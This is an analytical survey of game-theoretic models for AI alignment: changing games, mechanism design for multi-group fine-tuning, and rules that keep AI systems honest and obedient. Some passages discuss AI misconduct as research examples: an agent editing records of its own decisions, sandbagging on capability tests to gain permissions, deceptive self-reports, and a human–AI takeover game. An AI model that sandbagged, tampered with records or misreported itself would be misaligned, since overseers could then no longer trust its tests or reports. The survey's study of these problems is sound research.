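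If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, they can keep such errors from spreading by refusing to pay for machines that make too many copies. A firm that ends up with one of these machines has no reason to give it the electricity to make more than one copy, so they can't outgrow the efficient machines. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient and stable equilibrium exists in this case, though it requires the right prices. If buyers paid the same for every kind of machine, the faster copiers would spread even though everyone could identify them.

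Suppose instead that buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine makes, which can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. An efficient machine then always reads between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers scrap any machine that reads higher. If large errors are much rarer than small ones, a machine that makes 1.01 copies might read above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. It would then leave 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 surviving copies on average, and the ratio of faulty to efficient machines would double in about 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that some small fault always has such an advantage unless the measure is perfect.

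The proof relies on the assumption that the probability of an error shrinks smoothly to zero at the limits of the noise range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same faulty machine would read above 1.1 in 5% of cases and leave only about 0.96 surviving copies, so it would die out. The claim that even the slightest lack of transparency leads to disaster therefore doesn't hold for every kind of noise. The model also assumes that people can't modify the software and that each machine installs its own code on every machine it builds. A manufacturer that installed checked code on each new machine would prevent machines from passing on their own code.

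Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a response to Hendrycks, accepts that AIs could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision, but doubts that this is about to happen. In Ely and Szentes' model, people still control the electricity and decide which machines to buy, but their supervision fails because they can't see the trait they need to select against. Effective supervision therefore depends on how well people can inspect the machines, as well as on whether they choose them.

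Visibility has opposite effects in the two models. In Ely and Szentes' economy, it lets buyers reject harmful machines. In Ao and Wu's original model, it makes the constrained AI worth adopting, which exposes more conditional cooperators to exploitation. Making AI agents easier to identify could therefore do harm unless people can also refuse to deal with the agents they identify.

### Choosing preferences for strategic gain

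Selection works without anyone planning it, but people and AI agents might also choose preferences deliberately. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which people choose the preferences of their AI agents, which then bargain on their behalf. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a person can benefit from sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own. A developer may be able to choose an AI's preferences quite freely, whereas human negotiators have preferences that are hard to change.

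Suppose two owners each choose an agent to bargain over 10 units. An ordinary agent accepts any reasonable offer, and a stubborn one truly prefers no deal to anything less than 7. Two ordinary agents get 5 each. When a stubborn agent meets an ordinary one, the stubborn agent gets 7 and the ordinary one gets 3. Two stubborn agents reach no deal and get nothing. In the equilibrium where both owners choose at random, each picks a stubborn agent 40% of the time. Negotiations then fail 16% of the time, and the owners average 4.2 each, less than the 5 they would get if both used ordinary agents. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom".

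Strategic choice can also favor kinder preferences. If both owners can see each other's agents and the agents play a prisoner's dilemma, each owner does at least as well with a conditional cooperator as with a selfish agent. Two conditional cooperators can earn 3 each, while a conditional cooperator facing a selfish agent would defect and earn 1. As with natural selection, this depends on opponents knowing an agent's preferences, because hidden preferences can't win it trust or concessions.

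An agent might also change its own preferences between rounds, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, which would be like Bob's change except by choice. An ordinary agent that made itself stubborn would gain 2 against an ordinary opponent. But the change works only if it is hard to undo, because otherwise the opponent would have no reason to concede. The agent's owner would then be left with a stubborn agent after the negotiation, including in later dealings where the owner would have accepted less than 7.

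## Models in which the game itself changes

A negotiator that makes itself stubborn changes its preferences, but it still bargains over the same 10 units by the same rules. In other situations the game itself changes. Two fleets that overfish this year will have less to catch next year, although both want fish as much as before. An AI agent may find an action that its developer never thought of, or sign a contract that changes what everyone earns.

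Game theorists use different tools for these changes.

| What changes | Example | Formal tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs from the same actions** | Overfishing shrinks next year's catch | Stochastic game, or evolutionary game with environmental feedback |
| **Available actions** | An agent discovers that it can edit its own records | Game with unawareness |
| **Information** | Agents become able to read each other's code | Causal game |
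| **Players** | Machines build more machines | Evolutionary model of a population |
| **Rules, set by the players** | Two firms promise each other payments before competing | Game with a commitment stage |
| **Rules, set by an outsider** | A platform fines agents that break agreements | Mechanism design |

The categories overlap. Someone who picks an AI that rules out defection, as in Ao and Wu's model, makes a commitment by removing one of her own actions. A stochastic game can also include new actions or players if the modeler lists them in advance.

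### Stochastic games

Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) calls them the first general dynamic model of a game. In the definition Mertens and Neyman give in *Stochastic games have a value*, the game proceeds in stages and is always in one of finitely many states. At each stage, the players see the state and choose actions. The state and the actions together determine the current payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. The model includes repeated games, which have only one state, and Markov decision processes, which have only one player.

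In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor δ is the value today of earning 1 in the next round. If both players always cooperate, each earns a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).

If the game never changes and both players defect forever after a single defection, cooperation is stable when δ is at least 0.5. The earlier threshold for the chance of another round was also 0.5.

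Now suppose that any defection ruins a shared resource, and that both players get 0 forever after, whatever they do. A defector gets 5 and nothing more, so cooperation is stable if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

Less patient players can therefore sustain cooperation when defection destroys the resource. They also don't need to remember who defected, because the state of the resource carries that information. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy depends only on the current state and is a best reply from every state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* reports that Shapley proved such strategies exist when one player's gain is the other's loss, and that Fink extended the result to many players with any payoffs. Constant defection is the only Markov perfect equilibrium in the unchanging prisoner's dilemma, but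 in the depletion game, cooperating for as long as the resource lasts is also an equilibrium of this kind.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, but with δ at 0.5, two constant defectors earn only 1 each in the depletion game, compared with 2 each in the unchanging game. For cooperation to be stable, the resource also mustn't recover too easily. If it has a chance r of recovering after each ruined round, and the players go back to cooperating once it recovers, cooperation at δ = 0.5 is stable only if r is at most one half.

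### Feedback from the environment

These calculations show which behavior is stable for rational players, but not whether players who learn by trial and error will find it. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) simulates populations whose members try out simple strategies and copy the successful ones. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit of b₁ when the environment is rich or b₂ when it is poor. The environment is rich in the next round if both players cooperate, and poor otherwise.

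Win-stay, lose-shift is one strategy that can sustain cooperation. A player who uses it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round, and defects otherwise. Suppose c is 1, b₁ is 1.8 and b₂ is 1.2, and both players use this strategy. If one of them defects once, then after three rounds play is the same as it was before the defection.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
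|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep cooperating** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| **Defect once, environment always rich** | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| **Defect once, environment can become poor** | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A player gains by defecting if the environment stays the same, whether rich or poor, but not if defecting turns a rich environment into a poor one. In general, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of an unchanging game if b ≥ 2c, and of the changing game if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, which is easier to satisfy. In simulations with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, the population moved to nearly full cooperation in the changing game but not in either unchanging one.

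Cooperation depends heavily on the direction of the feedback. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight ways the number of cooperators could determine whether the next round is rich or poor. Players spent more time in the rich state under six of them, but cooperated under only two, in which mutual cooperation leads to the rich state and mutual defection to the poor one. Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection does damage. In a four-player version, the cooperation rate was 90% when defection did its full damage at once, 77% when the damage grew gradually with the number of defectors, 68% when it came late, and 15% when there was none.

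Harsher feedback can lower average payoffs. In a version close to the depletion example, each defection had some probability of ending all profitable interaction, and average payoffs were highest when that probability was small but above zero. This is probably because players sometimes defect by mistake or to experiment, so if every defection caused a collapse, one would eventually happen. Telling players about the environment can also reduce cooperation. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found some games in which cooperation requires precise information about the state, and others in which players cooperate most when they have no such information.

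Players in these simulations meet repeatedly and can answer defection with defection. In 2016, Joshua Weitz and colleagues modeled a large population whose members don't look ahead at all. Let x be the share of cooperators, which follows the replicator equation, and n the condition of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). The environment changes according to

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

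where θ is how strongly cooperators restore the environment, and ε is how fast it responds. The payoffs depend on n. Suppose they are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 when the environment is replete, and that the two actions swap payoffs when it is depleted, so that cooperating is always better there. The cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors' is then (1 − 2n)(1 + x). If θ is 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

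This system keeps cycling unless it starts exactly at its equilibrium. When the environment is good, defectors do better and spread. Once fewer than a third of the population cooperates, the environment declines. Cooperators then do better and spread, the environment recovers, and defectors spread again. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin, 2019) describes the same cycle in a model that tracks individuals separately. If AI agents were in such a cycle, a single measurement of their cooperation could give nearly any value.

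The cycle requires that cooperating be the better choice for an individual once the environment is depleted, which is an optimistic assumption. Hilbe and colleagues point out that if defectors do better in every environment and players meet only once, no feedback of this kind can save the cooperators. How fast the environment changes may also matter. Weitz and colleagues found lasting oscillations at any value of ε, but *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020) reports that in models where the environment also changes on its own, as when a resource grows back, the outcome depends critically on how fast the environment changes relative to the players' strategies.

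### Promises made before play

Players can also change a game deliberately. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie add an opening round in which each player makes binding promises to pay the other amounts that depend on what both do in the original game. The players then play that game with the payments included.

Promised payments seem to offer an easy way out of the prisoner's dilemma. If each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 3.

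But Row can do better with a different promise. She promises to hand back anything Column pays her, which cancels his offer, and to pay him 1.5 if he cooperates while she defects. Defecting is then worth 3.5 to her against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating is worth only 3 and 0. Column knows she will defect, so he would get 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. He cooperates, and Row gets 3.5. Column has the same reason to rewrite his own promise, so the promises that led to mutual cooperation aren't an equilibrium.

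Jackson and Wilkie proved that side payments don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing. A joint contract might make any defector pay the other player 3. Such a contract works better if it rules out side deals and takes effect only when both players sign, because a player who refuses to sign is then back in the original game with a payoff of 1. So the benefit of letting AI agents write contracts may depend less on what the contracts contain than on who has to agree to them and what the agents can add afterwards.

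### Changes that players do or don't know about

The effect of a new rule also depends on whether the players learn of it before they choose. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, introduced causal games to distinguish the two cases. A causal game is a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, decisions and payoffs. Each of these has a mechanism that determines how it comes about. A decision's mechanism is the player's strategy, and further arrows show which other mechanisms the player takes into account when choosing it. To model a rule change, one replaces a mechanism and follows the arrows to see what else changes.

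Suppose an authority starts to impose a fine of 3 on anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players hear about the fine first, cooperating becomes the better choice for both, and each gets 3. If they hear about it only after committing to their strategies, both defect and each gets 1 − 3 = −2. A developer who secretly changes the rules of a test to see how an AI agent reacts is studying the second case, and the results may poorly predict what the agent will do once the new rules are public.

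Causal games can represent a change in information in the same way. To let Column see Row's move before choosing his own, the modeler draws an arrow from her move to his decision. But the modeler can only draw arrows between nodes already in the diagram.

### Actions that nobody had thought of

Game theorists call a player unaware of an event if she has never conceived of it. She can't prepare for such an event, though she could prepare for one she merely thought very unlikely. They represent unawareness by giving each player her own version of the game, which may leave out actions that exist.

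Suppose a company deploys a purchasing agent and believes the agent can only accept or reject offers. While looking for a missing invoice, the agent finds a file that lets it edit the record of its past decisions. From then on the agent is playing a different game, and the equilibrium the company calculated no longer applies.

In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), Burkhard Schipper calls games like this "self-destroying", because playing one changes the players' understanding of it. Equilibrium usually describes behavior that can persist, so he asks where a series of discoveries might end. In his model, the players play sensibly in the game as they see it, may discover something, and then play again in an enlarged game. He proves that, from any starting game, at least one such process leads to a "self-confirming" game, in which play reveals nothing new and the players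 have no reason to change their behavior.

That guarantee is weaker than it may seem, since there can still be actions the agent hasn't discovered. If the agent comes across the file only when an invoice goes missing, the company will see steady behavior until that happens, which could take years. If a new supplier with careless paperwork then leaves out an invoice, the agent could find the file and change its behavior that same afternoon.

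### The Alignment Game

In the examples so far, players affect the payoffs or rules of later rounds. Developers and users of generative AI can also affect which outputs are available to choose from. Users post and share some of a model's outputs, and these end up in the training data for later models. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if this cycle repeats indefinitely.

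Their game has two players. The Owner, who develops the model, selects some of its outputs and trains the next model on them. The Public then selects some of the new model's outputs by sharing and upvoting them, and these join the dataset. Both select by a Bradley-Terry rule. If p(x) is the share of output x before a selection, its share afterwards is

p(x) × E[ K·e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(Y₁)} + … + e^{r(Y_{K−1})}) ]

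where r is the reward function of whoever is selecting, K is the number of outputs in each comparison, the Ys are the randomly drawn rivals of x, and E is the average over those draws. With K = 2, the share of x is multiplied by twice its chance of beating a random rival.

Suppose outputs are split equally between two kinds, A and B, and the Owner and the Public each prefer A two times in three. One selection raises A's share from 50% to 58%. After five rounds of two selections each, it is 98%. Repeated selection removes B even though nobody wanted it to disappear and it would win a third of its direct comparisons with A.

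Falahati and colleagues found three possible long-run results, depending on how far the two players' favorite outputs coincide.

| Owner's favorites | Public's favorites | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | A and B | A and B, in their original proportions |
| **A and B** | B and C | B |
| **A and B** | C | Whichever of A and B the Public likes better |

They call the first result a "consensus trap" because agreement between developers and users speeds up the loss of variety. In the last result, the Owner gets most of the power, which they attribute to the Owner moving first.

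That explanation is doubtful. In their equations, the Owner's selection alone determines what the next model produces, and it is unclear how much the Public's choices affect later models. Suppose the Owner next selects only from what the Public chose. Suppose also that the Owner prefers A to B 55% of the time and the Public prefers B to A 90% of the time. When B is rare, the Owner's selection multiplies its share by 0.9 and the Public's multiplies it by 1.8, so B grows by 62% a round and eventually takes over, even though the Owner moves first. The Owner's advantage must therefore come from controlling what the model learns from, and a developer that trained directly on whatever users shared could lose that advantage.

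Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the Owner's and the Public's favorites differ, no process of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- Outputs that only one player ranks highest keep a share in the long run.
- Swapping the two players' reward functions leaves the result unchanged.
- The result doesn't depend on which outputs were common at the start.

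They conclude that designers must choose which of these properties to give up. But their convergence results imply that the first always fails when favorites differ, even if designers give up the other two. To preserve variety, a designer would have to change the process. The theory assumes that human-made data shrinks to a negligible share of the dataset. If fresh human writing, split evenly between A and B, instead made up a tenth of the pool in each round, A's share in the example above would level off at about 91%.

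The experiments offer limited support. In one, Falahati and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and had the Owner and the Public select sentences by length. When their preferred lengths didn't overlap, the sentences settled at about four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words is a win for the Owner under the second range but a compromise under the first, since the Public wanted five or six.

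The players' preferences never change in this game. Falahati and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest a model in which the outputs of one generation shape the preferences of the people who select the next.

### Legal rights as a change of game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to change the game between humanity and an advanced AI whose goals differ from ours. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post that extends their model, describes the original game. Humanity and the AI simultaneously choose whether to attack, meaning to disable the other side permanently, or to leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, and a lone attacker gets 5,000. These are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs in thousands, so both sides attack.

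Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could change this by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade, and each side would lose future gains by destroying the other. Suppose trade is worth an extra 3,000 to each side as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Neither side has to adopt the other's goals, which is the proposal's main attraction for people who doubt that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

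However, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. With these numbers, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose peace. Rights make conflict avoidable, but the outcome then depends on trust, and humans and an AI with unfamiliar goals might have little trust in each other.

The gains from trade also have to be large enough for both sides. *From Conflict to Coexistence* compares two degrees of economic dependence. When the AI manages supply chains and power grids but could keep much of that infrastructure running after a war, peace is worth 3,500 to each side. Humanity would then prefer peace if the AI stayed peaceful, but the AI gets 4,000 from a surprise attack, so both sides attack as before. When the AI depends heavily on human labor and infrastructure, peace is worth 4,000 to each side, while a surprise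 attack is worth only 3,000 to the AI and 2,000 to humanity. Peace then becomes an equilibrium. The post's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

The most serious objection, I think most readers will find, concerns time.

The AI needs human workers only until it can replace them. If robots raise the value of a surprise attack to 4,500, the AI will again do better by attacking. If humanity sees this coming, it has a reason to strike first. It would get 2,000 by attacking a peaceful AI now, but if it waited and war came later, it would get only 500 plus whatever it earned in the meantime. Rights could even make this happen sooner, since an AI that can own property can buy robots.

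Trade also requires partners who can hold each other to their agreements. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) notes that cooperation usually depends on repeated dealings between identifiable partners, but that developers can retrain AI systems or deploy them through shells that obscure who is accountable. It is unclear whether a retrained AI still owes what the earlier version promised. The AI would also have to believe that human courts would enforce its rights against humans, even in a crisis.

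### Is a changing game just a larger fixed game?

A skeptic could say that none of these games really changes, because any changing game is a larger fixed game that existing theory already covers. The depletion game has two states and a fixed rule for moving between them. On this view, promises made before play are moves in a longer game, and a legal reform is another state.

This is correct whenever the modeler can list every possible state and the probability of every transition. Fink's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if there are finitely many players, states and actions. But the model can become very large, since twenty rules that can each be on or off already produce more than a million versions of a game.

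The claim is much less useful when the list is incomplete. A modeler could add a state called "something else happens", but would then have to say what it is worth. Suppose that defection in the prisoner's dilemma leads to an unknown state worth v per round to each player. Cooperation is stable if

δ ≥ 2/(5 − v).

If v is 0, this is the depletion game and the threshold discount factor is 0.4. If v is 1, it is the repeated game with permanent punishment and the threshold is 0.5. If v is 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. A modeler who knows only that v is between 0 and 3 has a valid fixed game but can say almost nothing about whether the players will cooperate.

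*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates cases in which one model reduces exactly to another from cases in which the two only look alike. Some games with several players and hidden information reduce exactly to a planning problem for one decision-maker, but using the reduction requires knowing the transition probabilities. An AI that treats the other players as part of its environment can rely on what it has learned only while their strategies stay fixed. If they are learning too, its environment keeps changing.

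### Optimization that defeats itself

Trivedi and colleagues base a broader criticism of AI research on this point. They call an approach "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, as developers do when they train a model on old data and score it on a fixed test. Once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The more the model exploits a pattern in the old data, the more reason others have to change their behavior, which destroys the pattern.

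Trivedi and colleagues imagine a scenario in which restaurant-booking agents make phantom reservations to keep their users' options open, until restaurants respond by overbooking. Suppose that, judged by past data, each phantom reservation is worth 1 to the user, and that m of them provoke enough overbooking to reduce the user's benefit by 0.1m². The agent's training score is m, but its real value is m − 0.1m². The real value peaks at 2.5 with five phantom reservations. Beyond five, raising the training score lowers the real value, which falls to zero with ten. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property, which holds when the direction of change that most improves training performance lowers performance after deployment.

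They give three reasons to doubt that even a very capable AI could predict how others will adapt. Large-scale deployment creates situations that no past data describes. People respond to predictions about them, so predicting is itself a move in the game. The number of possible combinations of responses is also too large to model. They add that even a perfect forecast wouldn't make it legitimate to decide for people who had no say.

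Part of this argument goes too far. The paper's formal model is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, with fixed states, actions and transition rules. The world seems to shift only to a player who ignores the others. A designer who knew the 0.1 in the booking example would choose five phantom reservations, or fewer if she cared about the restaurants, and nothing would undermine her choice. The proof also assumes that other people's adaptations are strong and hurt the AI's performance, but people who learn to use a tool well improve its performance.

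Accurate forecasting is sometimes possible even when a forecast changes behavior. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a percentage point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because she would then get 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would be correct.

Both examples still depend on knowing how people will respond, so that part of the argument holds. A developer may not be able to measure the response in a small trial, because restaurants have little reason to change their policies for an agent that makes one booking in a thousand, but may change them within days once it makes half of all bookings. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems against counterparts that adapt, but acknowledge that such a test is informative only if the simulated population responds as the real one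 would.

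## Designing the rules of the game

Restaurants can respond to phantom reservations by overbooking, but they can also take a deposit of 2 for every table and keep it if nobody comes. If phantom reservations are worth 1 each to a user, booking agents will stop making them. The restaurants only need to know that a phantom reservation is worth less than 2, so they don't need a detailed forecast of how the agents will adapt.

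Mechanism design is the branch of game theory in which a designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which the players' own choices produce it. In most other game theory, the analyst takes the rules as given and works out what the players will do. In alignment, the players may be people who tell a developer how a model should behave, or AI systems whose aims and abilities the developer doesn't know.

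### Making honesty the best choice

*Social Environment Design* (2024) gives the standard definition of a mechanism as a set of actions for each participant and a rule that turns every combination of actions into an outcome. Each participant has a type, the private information that determines how much she values each outcome. The designer picks the mechanism whose equilibrium best meets the designer's own objective. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* describes the usual difficulty, which is that the designer doesn't know the participants' preferences. The rules must therefore give participants a reason to reveal their preferences and turn what they reveal into a good outcome.

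Suppose two groups of employees share an AI assistant, and their company must choose between settings X and Y. Group A values X at 3, group B values Y at 4, and each values the other setting at 0. The company wants the setting that is worth more, which is Y, but it knows only what the groups report. If it follows the higher report, A will claim 5, B will claim 6, and the company will soon be unable to learn anything from the reports.

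Now suppose the winning group must pay the company whatever the losing group reported. If both are honest, B wins, pays 3 and gains 1. If A claims 5, it wins but pays 4 for something worth 3 to it. A group's report affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so it can't do better than report its true value, whatever the other group does. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules. This one has the strongest form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, because honesty is best even if others lie. A weaker form requires only that honesty is best when the others are honest too.

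The revelation principle makes the search for good rules much easier. Suppose the winner pays the amount it reported instead, and each group knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A winner that reported its true value would gain nothing, so in equilibrium each group reports half its value. The company could get the same result by asking for true values and halving them itself. No group would gain by lying, because a lie would have the same effect as reporting something other than half its value without the halving.

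The same method works for any equilibrium of any mechanism, since the designer can always promise to play each participant's strategy for her. So if no mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium achieves an outcome, no other mechanism does either. But the principle shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, and the participants may end up in another.

### Groups that exaggerate to steer a model

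Developers who train one model for people who disagree face the company's problem on a larger scale. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the RLHF Game. Several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, pay a provider to train a shared model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible answer. The provider then trains the model to maximize the total reward of all the groups' members, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

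The provider rescales each group's scores, for example so that they add up to 1, so a group gains nothing by multiplying all its scores by a thousand. But a group can still exaggerate the differences between answers. Suppose the starting model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and there are two groups with one member each. Group 1 values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while group 2 values A at 0.3 and B at 0.7. The table shows what happens with a KL penalty of weight 0.2 if group 2 is honest.

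| Group 1 reports | How often the model answers A | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Group 1's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 for A, 0.4 for B (true)** | 27% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| **1 for A, 0 for B** | 95% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

If the training is free, group 1 gains by exaggerating, and group 2 loses twice as much as group 1 gains. Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, any group that prefers some answers to others and places at least a little value on every answer can gain by misreporting, whatever the other groups report.

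The last column shows the payment that removes the temptation to exaggerate. The provider works out which model it would have trained if group 1 didn't exist, and charges group 1 the amount by which its presence makes everyone else worse off, counting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Exaggerating raises group 1's value by 0.14 but its payment by 0.35. Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, payment. The company in the earlier example used the simplest case, in which the winner pays the value the loser would have gained by winning.

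Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model. They first used one group that cared about harmlessness and another that cared about humor, then two groups that wanted different things from summaries. Without the payments, a group gained by overstating its size or downplaying the other group's preferences, but once the payments were added, honesty was best in every case they tried. The "groups" were reward models rather than people, and the researchers tried only those two ways of lying.

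Computing the payments takes a lot of processing, because the provider needs an extra training run for every group it leaves out. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which needs no extra training runs but weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which can lead to negative payments. They also prove that for common penalties, any other truthful payment rule differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, so a provider can't avoid the problem by choosing a different truthful rule. The method works only if the provider's goal is a sum of the groups' rewards, so it doesn't cover a provider that wants to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

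A provider could accept a little dishonesty instead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as ε-strategyproof if no labeler (a person who compares answers for the developer) can gain more than ε by misreporting. If ε is small enough, working out a profitable lie may not be worth the effort.

### Paying with influence

Charging people for their feedback is awkward, and Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace money with influence. In each round, labelers report how likely one answer is to be better than another, and the developer trains the model on a weighted average of their reports. It then observes which answer customers prefer and updates each labeler's weight:

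new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The customers' verdict is 1 if they prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. The error is the distance between the labeler's report and this verdict, and α sets how harshly the developer punishes errors.

Suppose a labeler thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being better. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it rises to 0.3. A labeler who wants as much weight as possible should therefore report exactly what she believes.

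Hao and Duan compare this weighting rule with two simpler rules. Giving everyone equal weight never identifies the most accurate labeler, so the developer keeps losing accuracy throughout training. Using the median usually discourages exaggeration, because someone who misreports can only push it away from her own view. But labelers in this game want the developer to choose their answer, so they try to guess the median, and their reports can converge on a number that none of them believes. Under the weighting rule, the loss per round compared with the best labeler shrinks toward zero, and the upper bound that Hao and Duan prove on it halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Their simulations used randomly generated labelers, so they test the mathematics but not how people behave.

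*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a harder version in which the platform can ask only one worker at a time and has to keep that worker honest while still learning whom to ask.

Whether such a rule elicits people's preferences depends on a hidden assumption in Hao and Duan's model, that each labeler believes customers' verdicts follow her own preference. Suppose a labeler favors short answers with probability 0.9 but knows that customers favor them only 30% of the time. Reporting 0.9 gives her an expected squared error of 0.57, while reporting 0.3 gives her 0.21. She will therefore report customers' preference instead of her own. That is useful to a developer who wants to predict customers, but not to one who wants to know what a minority of labelers think.

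### AI systems that can hide their abilities

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) make the AI system itself the participant. Its type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, and the information it has, none of which the designer knows for certain. Because the system acts after it reports, the rules must secure obedience as well as honesty. They must also deter a system from combining dishonesty with disobedience, by pretending to be weak to get a permission and then using it for something a weak system couldn't do.

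A capable system can imitate a weak one by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging", but a weak system can't imitate a capable one by passing a test that is beyond it. A "report" in this model can be any behavior before deployment that the developer takes into account, such as a test score, an answer in an interview or a record of good conduct during a trial period. Bergemann and colleagues proved that the revelation principle still holds when imitation works in only one direction.

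Rewards cannot bring about every behavior a designer wants. Suppose a designer wants to give a careful system wide access to a company's files and a reckless system narrow access, but can't tell which system is which. Wide access is worth 1 to the careful system and 3 to the reckless one, and narrow access is worth 0 to both. The reckless system will admit to being reckless only for a reward of at least 3. The careful system would then also claim to be reckless, since it would gain at least 3 and give up only 1. If the designer also rewards systems that say they are careful, the reward for admitting recklessness has to rise by the same amount, so no pair of rewards can get both systems to tell the truth.

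The general condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Suppose each type in a circle can imitate the next. If giving each type the next one's assignment would raise their total payoff, no rewards will make them all honest. The access the designer wants to assign here fails this condition, because it is worth 1 + 0 = 1 to the two systems, while the reverse would be worth 0 + 3 = 3.

The designer can avoid this circularity if only one system can imitate the other. Suppose only the reckless system can pass some difficult test. The designer can then attach the reward of 3 to passing it, so the reckless system has no reason to pretend to be careful, and the careful one can't claim the reward.

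A similar condition determines whether the system will obey after it has reported. For example, no reward based only on the action will make a medical AI treat the sick and leave the healthy alone if it gains more from treating the healthy. For rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the state of the world, Bergemann and colleagues proved that a designer can bring about a given behavior if and only if the system is physically able to carry it out and some such rewards satisfy both conditions. A computer can quickly check whether a given behavior meets these requirements, but finding the best behavior is harder.

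These results assume that a system adds the designer's rewards to its existing preferences and weighs both on the same scale. It is unclear what would count as such a reward for a deployed system. Permissions need a weaker assumption, because a developer can simply block an action.

### When test scores help

In Bergemann and colleagues' main example, which uses only permissions, an AI decides how much to spend on a task. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the AI sees it. The human loses the square of the difference between the amount spent and θ. The AI wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias, and can spend at most c, which measures its capability. The designer can cap the AI's spending and let the cap depend on the AI's score in a capability test.

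If the designer knows that a fully capable system has a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 1 − b = 0.75. The human's average loss is then 0.042, compared with 0.052 without a cap. The cap prevents some overspending but causes too little spending when θ is close to 1.

Now suppose the system is equally likely to be weak, with c = 0.8, or strong, with c = 1.

| | Bias of the weak system | Bias of the strong system | Best caps if the designer knew the type (weak, strong) | Best caps that leave no reason to sandbag |
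|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger systems are less biased** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| **Stronger systems are more biased** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

In the first case, the strong system gets the looser cap by showing what it can do. The weak system would also benefit from that cap but can't pass the test. The designer does as well as if she knew each system's capability and bias.

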